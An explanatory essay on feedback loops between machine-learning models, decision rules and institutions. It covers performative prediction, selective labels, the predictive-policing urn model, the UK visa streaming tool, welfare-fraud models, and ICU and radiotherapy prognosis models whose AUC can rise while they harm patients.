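# Feedback loops between AI models, rules, human decisions and governance

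## What a feedback loop is and what it can change

A feedback loop is a chain of causes through which a system's output changes its later input. Such a loop forms around a machine-learning model when an organisation acts on the model's output and then builds the next version from data that those actions helped produce. Banks, hospitals, police forces and online platforms all do this to some degree. Performative prediction, the branch of computer science that studies these effects, is named after cases where deploying a model changes the data later used to judge it. The same actions can also alter the people, definitions, rules and goals around a model, so the subject extends beyond computer science, and an organisation that inspects only the model will miss those changes.

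### One lender

A lender has some years of loan records. Each record contains features, which are what the lender knew about the borrower, such as income, debts and credit score. It also contains a label, the recorded answer for a past case, which here is "repaid" or "defaulted". The lender uses these records to fit a model, a program that has learned from data to produce an output, here a probability of default. Fitting requires an objective, the measurable quantity that training raises or lowers. This lender trains its model to lower the average gap between forecast and label, as a proxy for what its owners want, which is to earn money from people who repay.

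A decision rule turns the forecast into an action, such as lending if the probability of default is below 20 per cent. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) maps most automated decisions about people onto this structure of features, prediction and threshold. An override is a human decision that departs from the model's recommendation, as when a loan officer refuses someone the rule would accept. Deployment means using a particular version of the model on real applicants. A year later the lender knows who repaid and retrains the model, which means fitting a new version to the data gathered since the last deployment.

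In a closed loop, a system's decisions affect its later inputs. This can happen without retraining. A borrower who repays a loan gets a better credit score, so the same unchanged model gives that borrower a lower probability of default next time. Retraining alone does not close a loop. If the lender retrained its model on repayment records bought for a random sample of all borrowers in the country, the model would change from year to year, but the lender's own decisions would have almost no effect on the data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) calls this an open-loop system with memory.

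Engineers worked with closed loops long before anyone built a credit model. The mathematician Norbert Wiener generalized the idea in *Cybernetics* (1948), with examples such as a thermostat and a hand reaching for a pencil. Both work by using the remaining error to adjust the next action.

### Gain and delay

A reinforcing loop enlarges a change and a balancing loop counteracts it. The gain is how much of a change returns after one trip round the loop.

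Say a clerical fault adds one percentage point to the recorded default rate of one town, every year. The retrained model forecasts one point more default there, the lender charges the town's borrowers more interest, and the dearer loans push some of them into a default they would otherwise have avoided. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, open their review of the field with this same mechanism. If each extra point of forecast produces g points of extra real default, the records are wrong by 1 in the first year, by 1 + g in the second and by 1 + g + g² in the third. As long as g lies between 0 and 1, the error approaches

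1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g).

If a fault adds one point of error every year, the total error approaches two points at g = 0.5 and ten points at g = 0.9. At g = 1 the total grows by a full point every year without limit, and above 1 the yearly additions themselves grow. A fault that occurs only once has a milder effect, which shrinks to a fraction g of its size with each round when g is below 1 but never fades at g = 1.

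A default rate cannot pass 100 per cent, of course, so a real runaway stops somewhere. Pagan and colleagues point out that saturation of this sort can stabilise a reinforcing loop. They also warn that a balancing loop carries no guarantee of stability, and the lender shows why. Let it respond to a high forecast by phoning borrowers and offering an easier schedule, so that a higher forecast now lowers default and g is negative. At g = −0.5 the one-point fault settles at two thirds of a point. At g = −1.5 the error runs 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 and swings ever wider, because each year's phone calls answer last year's forecast. (Pagan and colleagues add that reinforcing feedback always destabilises a linear system. That seems too strong: the interest-rate loop above is linear and settles whenever g is below 1.)

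Delay is the time one round of the loop takes. At g = 0.5, the error reaches 94 per cent of its final size in four rounds. At g = 0.9, it takes seven rounds to pass half its final size and 22 to reach 90 per cent. That is 22 years for a lender that retrains yearly and 22 days for a platform that retrains every night. In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) count speed among the differences between present systems and older technology, since companies can retrain present systems with little or no human oversight. Long delays are also dangerous, because a strong loop can look like a small fixed error for years, and a correction that arrives a round late may push in the wrong direction.

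### Five places where a decision comes back

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions and sorted the loops into five kinds, according to which part of the process the decision alters. Lending can contain all five.

If the lender turns down most applicants from one town, fewer people from that town will apply next year, which is a sampling feedback loop. An individual feedback loop changes the borrower's real circumstances. For example, a plumber who buys a van with the loan may earn more than one who was refused. A feature feedback loop changes the borrower's recorded characteristics, such as a credit score that rises after a repaid loan and falls after a default. The interest rate affects whether the loan is repaid, which creates an outcome feedback loop once the result enters the training data. Finally, the lender learns about repayment only from people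 it lent to, so its decisions determine its future training data, which Pagan and colleagues call the ML model feedback loop.

The hardest distinction to draw is between a change in the person and a change in the feature recorded about them. An applicant who opens several credit lines to raise a score changes only the record, while one who pays off an old debt also changes their own financial position. Pagan and colleagues call loops "adversarial" when people react strategically to the decision rule, and they concede that much of the literature does not clearly separate the two cases. The remedies differ, because better measurement corrects a misleading feature but does not help a person whom earlier refusals made poorer. The data describe that person's situation correctly, and the injustice lies in how it came about.

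To test whether the loops make bias worse, Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups, a single item to recommend, and a model that predicts interest from past clicks. They switched on one loop at a time.

| Loop | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Users without a recommendation leave; newcomers join in proportion to the groups already present | The less interested group falls from 504 users to 89 in 10,000 steps |
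| Individual | A recommendation pulls a user's interest towards the item, and its absence pushes interest away | Interests polarise and the gap between the groups widens |
| Feature | Records at first understate one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1; new observations are accurate | The understatement shrinks to about zero within 50,000 steps |
| ML model | The first model is uninformative; the platform records clicks only from users who got the recommendation | Forecast errors vanish quickly for the keener group and much later for the other |
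| Outcome | A recommendation raises the chance of a click by 20 per cent, and its absence lowers it by as much | Forecasts end about 0.2 away from users' true interest and stay there |

Loops can thus reinforce a bias, perpetuate it or reduce it. In the sampling result, the two groups began at nearly equal size, so the loop created the imbalance rather than amplifying an existing shortage. The reduction in bias found for features assumes that new observations are accurate. If a lender's credit scores had a consistent error, the loop would not correct it.

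The simulation shows what each loop can do under stated conditions, but how often real systems meet those conditions remains an open question. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, this is hard to determine partly because the available data typically record what users chose but not the recommendations they saw beforehand, and because outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their models.

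### What the five loops leave fixed

In this scheme, a decision can change the applicants and the records, and the changed records can change the model. The lender does not change. "Default" still means ninety days without a payment, the cut-off stays at 20 per cent, loan officers judge as they always did, and training lowers the same average error. Pagan and colleagues describe their classification as easy to extend. Holding these things constant probably does little harm over a few rounds of retraining, but it is a poor assumption over ten years.

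A category is a class into which the lender sorts cases, together with its definition. If forecasts for people with irregular pay keep failing, the lender may create a category for them, and all later records will include it. After a bad year the credit committee may tighten the cut-off to 15 per cent, or write a standing exception for doctors. Officers who have read scores for five years may stop forming their own estimates, and then their overrides no longer provide the independent check that the lender assumes they do. The objective can also change. A low default rate may start as a means to profit and become the target that decides managers' bonuses. Baumann finds a gap between the accuracy and efficiency that developers usually optimise and the values that society expects these systems to uphold. A feedback loop that changes the objective could widen that gap without anyone choosing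 to.

These things change at different speeds. Forecasts differ with every applicant, the model changes at each retraining, the cut-off changes perhaps once a quarter, and habits of judgement, definitions and objectives change over years. The slow parts still matter because they help to set the gain of the fast ones. Suppose the lender measures g = 0.5 in its interest-rate loop and later makes its prices respond 1.8 times as steeply to the forecast, without changing the model. Then g rises to 0.9, and the same clerical fault will grow to ten points instead of two.

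The credit scores in the lender's first training set already reflected whom earlier lenders had accepted and at what price. In *The problem of researching a recursive society*, Beer (2022) calls this layering of loops "data coiling" and argues that it has no discoverable point of origin where data gathering is thoroughly built into social life. The piece is a commentary and contains no measurements, but its claim is hard to dispute for credit scores.

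### Stable, accurate, desirable, correctable

Judging a feedback loop involves at least four properties, and a system can have any of them while lacking another. Calling a loop simply good or bad, as people often do, hides these differences.

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable in which depositors believe a false rumour that a sound bank is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails, which makes the rumour true. Merton remarks that the prophet will then cite events as proof of having been right all along. He also describes the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that it fails to come true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) gives a stricter definition, under which the belief must bring about its own truth and at least some of those involved must wrongly think that it merely reflected how things were. A lender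 meets both conditions if it raises prices because it forecasts defaults, the higher prices cause defaults, and it then reads those defaults as confirmation of the forecast.

Economists asked whether a public forecast can be accurate. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast makes it wrong, because people act on it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied that a correct public forecast can exist. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the argument in its simplest form. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The graph of R is then a curve across a square. If the curve has no breaks, it must somewhere meet the diagonal on which the outcome equals the forecast, and a forecast at that point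 comes true after publication.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) notes that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster has to know R in full, including how far people will believe the forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that in a fuller model of an exchange economy, a correct forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

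A lender's forecast can be accurate even when it causes some of the defaults it predicts. Suppose 5 per cent of borrowers would default at the standard interest rate, and each percentage point of forecast default adds half a point to the actual rate by making loans more expensive, so that R(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p. The only forecast that comes true is 10 per cent, which is double the original 5 per cent, as the gain formula gives. This forecast is also performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data the model has brought about returns the same model. Repeated retraining will reach it if the data respond weakly enough to the model. But the lender's higher interest rates cause half the defaults, and its records don't show this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

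Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, generalises the example. Where forecasts affect outcomes but not features, a forecaster can always find accurate predictions efficiently by deploying forecasts and observing the outcomes, without knowing R and even if R has breaks. "Accurate" here means calibrated, so the event occurs in about 30 per cent of the cases with a 30 per cent forecast, both overall and within each group that the forecaster has chosen to check. When outcomes are yes-or-no, such predictions are also stable. They can still be useless. If borrowers default exactly as often as the lender forecasts, a forecast of 50 per cent for everyone comes true but doesn't help the lender identify who will default, and it has the largest squared error possible in this example. A forecast of zero also comes true, with no error and no defaults.

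A lending model can easily be stable but inaccurate. A lender that never lends in one town gathers no evidence there, so it can retrain forever without correcting a mistaken view of the town. In a recession, a lender may refit its model every month and find each version accurate for a few weeks, so the model is accurate but not stable. Testing forecasts against outcomes can't settle whether a state is desirable, because that depends on what people want from lending.

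Correctability is a separate property. It is how easily people can notice an error, trace it, stop it and undo it, including its effects on other people. Suppose two lenders have the same forecast of 10 per cent default, and the forecasts are equally stable. One offers the standard rate to a few hundred randomly chosen applicants each year, regardless of their forecasts, and keeps dated copies of its models and rules. It will see 5 per cent default in that sample and can work out why. The other lender can't do this because it has neither the sample nor the records.

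*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) concludes that the right response to performativity is continuous institutional engagement rather than seeking an equilibrium. This contrast seems overstated, because auditors can hardly examine a rule that changes every week. A settled system gives them time, even if it produces less evidence of its own faults. In either case, the hardest part is undoing the loop's effects. A lender can restore last year's model in minutes, but borrowers who defaulted at the newer model's higher rates still have the default on their credit records, and the next lender's model uses it as an input.

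## Decisions that determine which data a model learns from

A lender sees repayment only from its own borrowers, and a benefits inspector learns about fraud only from the claims the office opens. Both keep records with selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determined which cases have a recorded outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes the term from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example was bail. Bail risk scores forecast whether a released defendant will miss the court date or commit another crime, but nobody can observe this for defendants whom a judge detains before trial.

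A lender gathers evidence about the people it trusts with loans. If it wrongly trusts a group, it loses money and learns from the mistake, but if it wrongly distrusts a group, it gets no evidence that would correct it. An inspector gathers evidence about the people they suspect, so the mistake that goes untested is misplaced trust. An inspector who wrongly suspects a group will open its files and find little fraud, but will recognize the mistake only by dividing the number of frauds found by the number of files opened. If the inspector just counts frauds, most will turn up wherever the office looks most.

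*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls training only on accepted cases the naive solution. Suppose 100 applicants look identical in a lender's records, and a loan officer who has met them accepts 60. Six of the 60 default, while 12 of the 40 refused applicants would have. A model trained on the accepted applicants learns a default rate of 10 per cent for a group whose true rate is 18 per cent. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when the decision-maker saw something the model lacks, the data only narrow the answer to a range. A single answer requires that acceptance be unrelated to the outcome among applicants with the same recorded features, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance.

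A fixed cut-off breaks the second condition. If the lender refuses everyone with a forecast above 20 per cent, its new records contain nobody like them, and reweighting cannot make up for their absence. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail here even when the records contain everything the decision-maker saw. They propose using experts' judgements, where these are consistent, to fill in some of the missing outcomes. This helps if the experts are right, but if they consistently refuse good applicants, it adds their mistake to the training data.

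### Two districts and an urn

Predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur and sends patrols there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one officer, two districts and an urn. The urn holds a red ball for every crime on record in district A and a black ball for every one in district B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The aim is to give a district with 60 per cent of the crime 60 per cent of the patrols. The model is favourable to the police because it assumes that patrols find crime at exactly the true rate in the district they visit.

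If crime is equally common in both districts, the next ball added is red with a probability equal to the current share of red balls, so the share does not change on average. This loop has a gain of 1. An error in the starting records never fades, and the records will not show that the districts are alike, however long the officer patrols. In the long run the share settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black, the final share will probably fall within ten points of 60 per cent, although the correct share is 50 per cent.

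Now let a visit find a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B. The next ball added is red with probability

0.10x / [0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)].

From equal shares, B gains the next ball with probability 52.4 per cent, which is its correct share of patrols. But once B holds 52.4 per cent of the balls, it gains the next one with probability 54.8 per cent, and this probability keeps rising as B's share grows. The share can settle only where the next ball leaves it unchanged on average, so the expression above must equal x. This simplifies to x(1 − x) = 0, so the share can settle only with all patrols in A or all patrols in B. The first is unstable, because B gains more than its share even when it has only a few black balls. All patrols therefore end up in B with probability one, although it has only a tenth more crime than A.

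This result describes a limit that the model may approach very slowly. A's count grows roughly as the 10/11 power of B's. If each district starts with 100 recorded crimes, B needs about 205,000 to hold two thirds of the total, and one officer would take thousands of years to find that many. More patrols, a larger difference in crime or a shorter memory all speed up the drift.

The Oakland simulation used two districts with a larger difference in crime. Its data came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which compared the city's police records of drug crime with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Ensign and colleagues took the two districts with the most recorded incidents, 609 and 379, and put one ball in the urn for each incident. The survey data implied 3.69 and 2.82 drug offences a day, so the first district should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols.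 Each ball had a 1 per cent chance of being removed in each round, to imitate the limited training window of PredPol, then the best-known commercial product. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first district's share of patrols moved towards 100 per cent. When Ensign and colleagues replaced the urn with PredPol's published algorithm, the shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle at 56.7 per cent, so it also failed, though not by sending every patrol to one district.

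Police records also include crimes that residents report, and those reports come from both districts wherever the officer is. They move the urn back towards the true shares. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight in the Oakland example, the urn settles at about 60 per cent under the formula in Ensign and colleagues. The error then falls from 43 points to three, which a police chief would hardly notice. If discoveries carry nine tenths of the weight, the urn settles at 78 per cent. Some error always remains, because discoveries increase with the number of visits as well as with the amount of crime. The calculation assumes that residents of both districts report crime at the true rate, whatever the police do. Lum and Isaac doubt this, because willingness to call the police varies with how much a community trusts them.

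### Repairing the count

The urn fails because it is updated with the number of crimes found, without adjusting for the number of visits it took to find them. Ensign and colleagues correct this by drawing a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime, and adding the new record only if the second ball's colour differs from the first's. A crime found in A is therefore added with probability 1 − x, and one found in B with probability x. If λ_A and λ_B are the true crime rates, the chance of adding a red ball on a given day is x · λ_A · (1 − x), and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − x) · λ_B · x. The shared factor x(1 − x) cancels, so red and black balls are added in the ratio of λ_A to λ_B.

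Suppose the officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in A and 100 in B, and finds a crime on one day in ten in either place. The raw records show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The filter keeps one in ten of the records from A and nine in ten of those from B, which leaves nine records from each area.

Survey statisticians have used the same idea since Horvitz and Thompson published it in 1952. If some people are more likely than others to enter a sample, dividing each answer by that person's probability of inclusion removes the distortion. Here 90 divided by 0.9 and 10 divided by 0.1 both give 100. The filter does this by discarding records instead of weighting them. It keeps a crime from A with probability 1 − x, which equals x(1 − x) divided by x, so the probability of keeping a crime is inversely proportional to the probability of a visit. Residents' reports do not need this filter because they do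 not depend on the patrol.

In the Oakland simulations, the repaired urn settled at the correct shares. PredPol with filtered inputs fluctuated around those shares and remained quite noisy. A police department could use the method without access to the vendor's code, because the filter changes only the input data.

The repair assumes that a police visit reveals the same fraction of crime in every district, and that the fraction residents report is also the same across districts. Calculation cannot establish either assumption. Suppose crime is equal in both districts, but officers in A record twice as many of the offences they encounter. If the repaired urn uses only crimes that officers discover, it will send two thirds of the patrols to A, and the records will make this look justified. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and by type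 of crime, and that their solution might then stop working.

### Evidence from real patrols

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on Oakland's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although drug use was roughly equal according to survey data. This disparity came from the skewed starting record, without any feedback. To study feedback, they assumed that officers in a targeted square would find 20 per cent more crime and fed the extra incidents back into the algorithm. It then forecast an ever-larger gap between targeted squares and the rest. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size depends on the assumed 20 per cent.

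PredPol responded that it did not forecast drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. To the related objection that PredPol uses crime reports rather than arrests, Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. That reply only partly answers the objection, since a drug offence usually enters the reports because an officer found it.

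The algorithm in the main experiment used data on burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which are crimes that victims report. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests from this randomised trial, which ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the algorithm or a police analyst chose that day's boxes, and the officers did not know which. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days (p = 0.70). There were about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts' boxes, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions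 and lower in the third.

The Markup (2021) points out that PredPol's founders carried out this research. The design also limits what the research can show about feedback. It compares the algorithm with analysts who may have shared any bias in the records. And because algorithm days and analyst days alternated within each division, a feedback loop that built up over months would have affected both.

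*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) comes closer to measuring the loop. On 20 November 2019, a large American jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol used to choose which map boxes to patrol. The software kept computing the old boxes without showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare patrolled boxes with boxes of similar risk that got no extra patrols. The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, and there were signs that they increased recorded traffic incidents. Extra patrols therefore lower later burglary forecasts and raise later traffic forecasts, so the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime. Arrests for serious violent crime and in traffic incidents also became more racially unequal.

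Together, the field studies give little support to the idea that every such system enters a runaway feedback loop. The urn model is probably a good guide for offences that officers record by looking for them, such as drug and traffic offences, but a poor one for crimes that victims report. Simulations still find that patrols become concentrated. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, patrols are less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day.

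The original products have largely gone. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a review from July 2026, reports that Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020 and that SoundThinking later absorbed PredPol's clients. Prediction is now built into broader police software, where outsiders find it harder to examine. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme that searches licence-plate records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags vehicles for officers to stop. If the agency trains later versions on the results of those stops, the training data will cover the patterns it already distrusted but not the drivers it let pass.

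### The visa tool that counted refusals

In 2015 the British Home Office began using a "Streaming Tool" to rate each visa application red, amber or green. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), caseworkers had to spend more time on red applications and justify any approval to a more senior officer. Applicants from nationalities on a "suspect" list got red automatically. A nationality could join the list through a high number of "adverse events", which included overstaying a visa, working without permission and having an application refused. Red ratings led to more refusals, which kept the nationality on the list and so produced more red ratings.

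This loop is worse than the urn because it counts refusals, which are the department's own decisions, whereas each ball in the urn stands for a crime that someone observed. Inverse-probability weighting could not have fixed the tool, because even an accurate count of refusals does not show how many visitors broke the rules.

About 99.5 per cent of applications rated green succeeded, against 48.59 per cent of those rated red. Campaigners cited the gap as evidence that the colour swayed caseworkers. It might equally reflect real differences between applications, and the success rates alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Even unbiased caseworkers would create some feedback loop, because they would find more grounds for refusal in applications they searched for longer. The official inspector of borders had warned in 2017 that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making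 tool" and that the department's checks took no account of confirmation bias.

In early 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the legal group Foxglove challenged the Home Office's visa streaming tool. They argued that it discriminated by nationality, contrary to the Equality Act 2010, and that it was irrational because it rated a nationality as risky on the basis of its own earlier ratings. Foxglove says in *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* that it recognised the problem from American research on predictive policing. On 3 August government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool "pending a redesign". EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications* reports that the Home Office rejected the allegations. No court ruled on them.

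*An inspection of visit visa operations* (Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, 2023) reports that staff then sorted applications by four criteria about the applicant: recent travel, the cost of the trip relative to income, steady employment and length of stay. An applicant who met three of them went to a junior caseworker. In October 2021 the department brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination. A nationality is now listed because of its number of asylum claims or its refusal rate under two paragraphs of the immigration rules on false statements and deception.

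The new loop is narrower, because most refusals no longer count and asylum claims are made by applicants, not caseworkers, but it still exists. Caseworkers who examine some nationalities more closely will find more false documents among them, and the resulting refusals help determine the next list, which officials refresh about twice a year. The inspectors judged that the system appeared to comply with equality law and that caseworkers decided applications on their merits, but they also found that 13 of the 45 risk profiles they checked were past their review date. The Home Office welcomed the report's view that the old tool's ethical problems had been "designed out", though that view seems too generous about the feedback loop.

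*Visas* (Malhotra, 2024), a minister's written answer to Parliament, states that neither the Streaming Tool nor its replacement used artificial intelligence. A list, a counting rule and a traffic-light rating were enough to create the feedback loop.

### Welfare-fraud models

Welfare agencies face the same problem as inspectors, and some have hardly looked for it. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The French agency CNAF said it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam consulted experts, ran bias tests and asked for the views of people the model would affect, according to the Pulitzer Center. But a test that compares a model's flags with investigators' past findings will miss whatever the investigators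 missed.

The best-documented current case is a model that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses on requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the model learned from historical claimant data and fraud referrals. It passes high-risk requests to a caseworker, who makes the decision. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, from the national auditor, the NAO, reports that the department's fairness analysis, published in July 2025, found that the model referred too many older claimants and non-UK nationals for review, and that those groups were more likely to have to supply further evidence. Training on past referrals could produce this pattern if officials used to refer those groups more readily, though the published results do not establish the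 cause. In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, reported assurances that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. The model could still refer too many non-UK nationals, because other recorded facts may correlate with nationality.

Unlike the police systems, this one has a comparison group selected without its scores, because caseworkers also review a random sample of requests. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that the model is around three times as effective as that sample at identifying fraud risk. Yet the DWP told members of Parliament that it has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests. It infers the total from wider statistics, which gave a range of £0 to £60 million for 2024/25. A random sample good enough to show a threefold advantage ought to yield at least a rough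 fraud rate, but this one may be too small, or its strata may not represent all requests. Its labels are caseworkers' findings, so any fraud that caseworkers cannot recognise is missing from both the sample and the training data.

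## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. A hospital usually finds out what happened to its patients, but only under the treatment each one received, and doctors may have chosen that treatment because of a model's forecast. If they did, anyone who uses the hospital's records to judge or retrain the model will confuse the effects of the patient's illness with the effects of the doctors' response to the forecast.

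### Forecasts of death and forecasts of shock

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical cases, the first of which involves a self-fulfilling forecast. A hospital rations ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and refuses it to patients whose forecast chance of survival is below 10 per cent. The model forecasts a 9 per cent chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They go without ECMO and die, and when the hospital retrains the model on those deaths, the forecast falls to zero. Even if the technology improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's records cannot show it.

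In the second case, a model forecasts which patients with sepsis will suffer a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone to the patients at high risk, which prevents the drop. The forecast is self-defeating, and an evaluator who compares forecasts with outcomes will conclude that the model overestimates the risk. The hospital might then abandon a model that was helping to prevent shock.

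Whether a prediction fulfils or defeats itself depends on the decision rule applied to it. A forecast of death tends to come true if doctors use it to ration treatment, and to prove wrong if they use it to send patients to intensive care. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* describes a team that built a model to predict deaths in hospital and agreed to use it for early conversations about palliative care and the goals of treatment. During a planning meeting, someone asked whether it could also triage patients. That would have created a different feedback loop from the same scores, and the team's earlier accuracy tests could not have shown its effects.

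Balcarcel and colleagues offer illustrations rather than measurements, and they note that there is little evidence that intensive-care models improve outcomes. Better evidence for self-fulfilling predictions comes from the bedside tests that doctors combine after cardiac arrest to forecast whether a comatose patient's brain will recover. According to *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*, withdrawal of life support after a poor forecast is the most common cause of death among these patients. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports a cohort in which almost all deaths from brain injury occurred through withdrawal of life support. Doctors in that cohort also limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

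Suppose a test marks 100 patients as hopeless, and ten of them would have woken with continued treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, all of them die and the test appears to have been right every time. *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients* calls this a classical bias that typically makes such tests look better than they are. The size of the bias is hard to establish. The literature contains only single case reports of good recovery after a poor forecast, but such reports would be rare anyway if most of these patients lose treatment. Studies from places where law, culture or religion rules out withdrawal are less exposed to the bias. Some trials also guard against it. The protocol in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* forbids doctors to withdraw treatment merely because they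 presume a poor outcome before the formal assessment, which takes place at 72 hours or later.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that machine learning could bring more certainty to the factors behind a judgement that treatment is futile. Relying on it for that certainty is risky, because a model trained on records from hospitals that withdraw treatment will partly be predicting what earlier doctors considered futile.

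### How a harmful model can pass its tests

Hospitals commonly judge a model by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient who has the outcome higher than a random patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC measures discrimination, which is how well the model separates the two groups. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines the conditions under which a model harms patients while its AUC holds steady or rises.

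The paper's main example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A medical centre has been treating everyone and wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it decides to treat only those whom a model predicts will live longest. The model uses the tumour's growth rate, because patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The new rule therefore withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited. They die even sooner, and the model distinguishes patients who die early from those who live longer better than it did before.

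The proof uses a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. Before deployment, the hospital treated everyone or no one. Afterwards, it treats only patients whose forecast exceeds a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Treatment therefore changes for exactly one of the two groups defined by the feature, and any change in AUC comes from that group. Deployment is harmful if it takes away a treatment that would have helped that group, or adds one that hurts it. If the hospital reserves treatment for patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment helps both groups, the AUC cannot fall. These conditions do not depend on the model's accuracy on historical data.

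The following invented figures show the consequence, with 100 patients in each group.

| Change in treatment | Before | After | AUC | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From everyone to good prognosis only | Good prognosis: 60 survive; poor: 40 | Good: 60; poor: 20 | 0.60 to 0.71 | 20 more deaths |
| From no one to good prognosis only | Good prognosis: 60 survive; poor: 40 | Good: 80; poor: 40 | 0.60 to 0.71 | 20 fewer deaths |
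| From no one to high risk only | High risk: 40 go into shock; low: 10 | High: 15; low: 10 | 0.70 to 0.56 | 25 fewer cases of shock |

AUC rises by the same amount in a hospital with 20 extra deaths as in one with 20 fewer. In the shock example, AUC drops because treatment has made the high-risk patients nearly as safe as everyone else, leaving little difference in risk for the model to detect. A hospital that withdrew every model with an AUC below 0.6 would keep the radiotherapy model and lose the one that prevented shock.

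Calibration, which compares forecasts with actual frequencies, does pick up these changes. The radiotherapy model forecast 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20 per cent survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed the predicted outcome for anyone. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only where the change did not affect that outcome. Their conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions seems slightly too strong, even for their own example. If doctors used a model to withdraw radiotherapy only from patients the treatment did not help, survival would stay the same and those patients would be spared the side effects.

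Retraining removes the warning sign of poor calibration. Once the centre refits its model to the new records, the forecast for fast-growing tumours falls to 20 per cent and matches outcomes under the new rule. Discrimination and calibration then both look good, even though these patients still go untreated.

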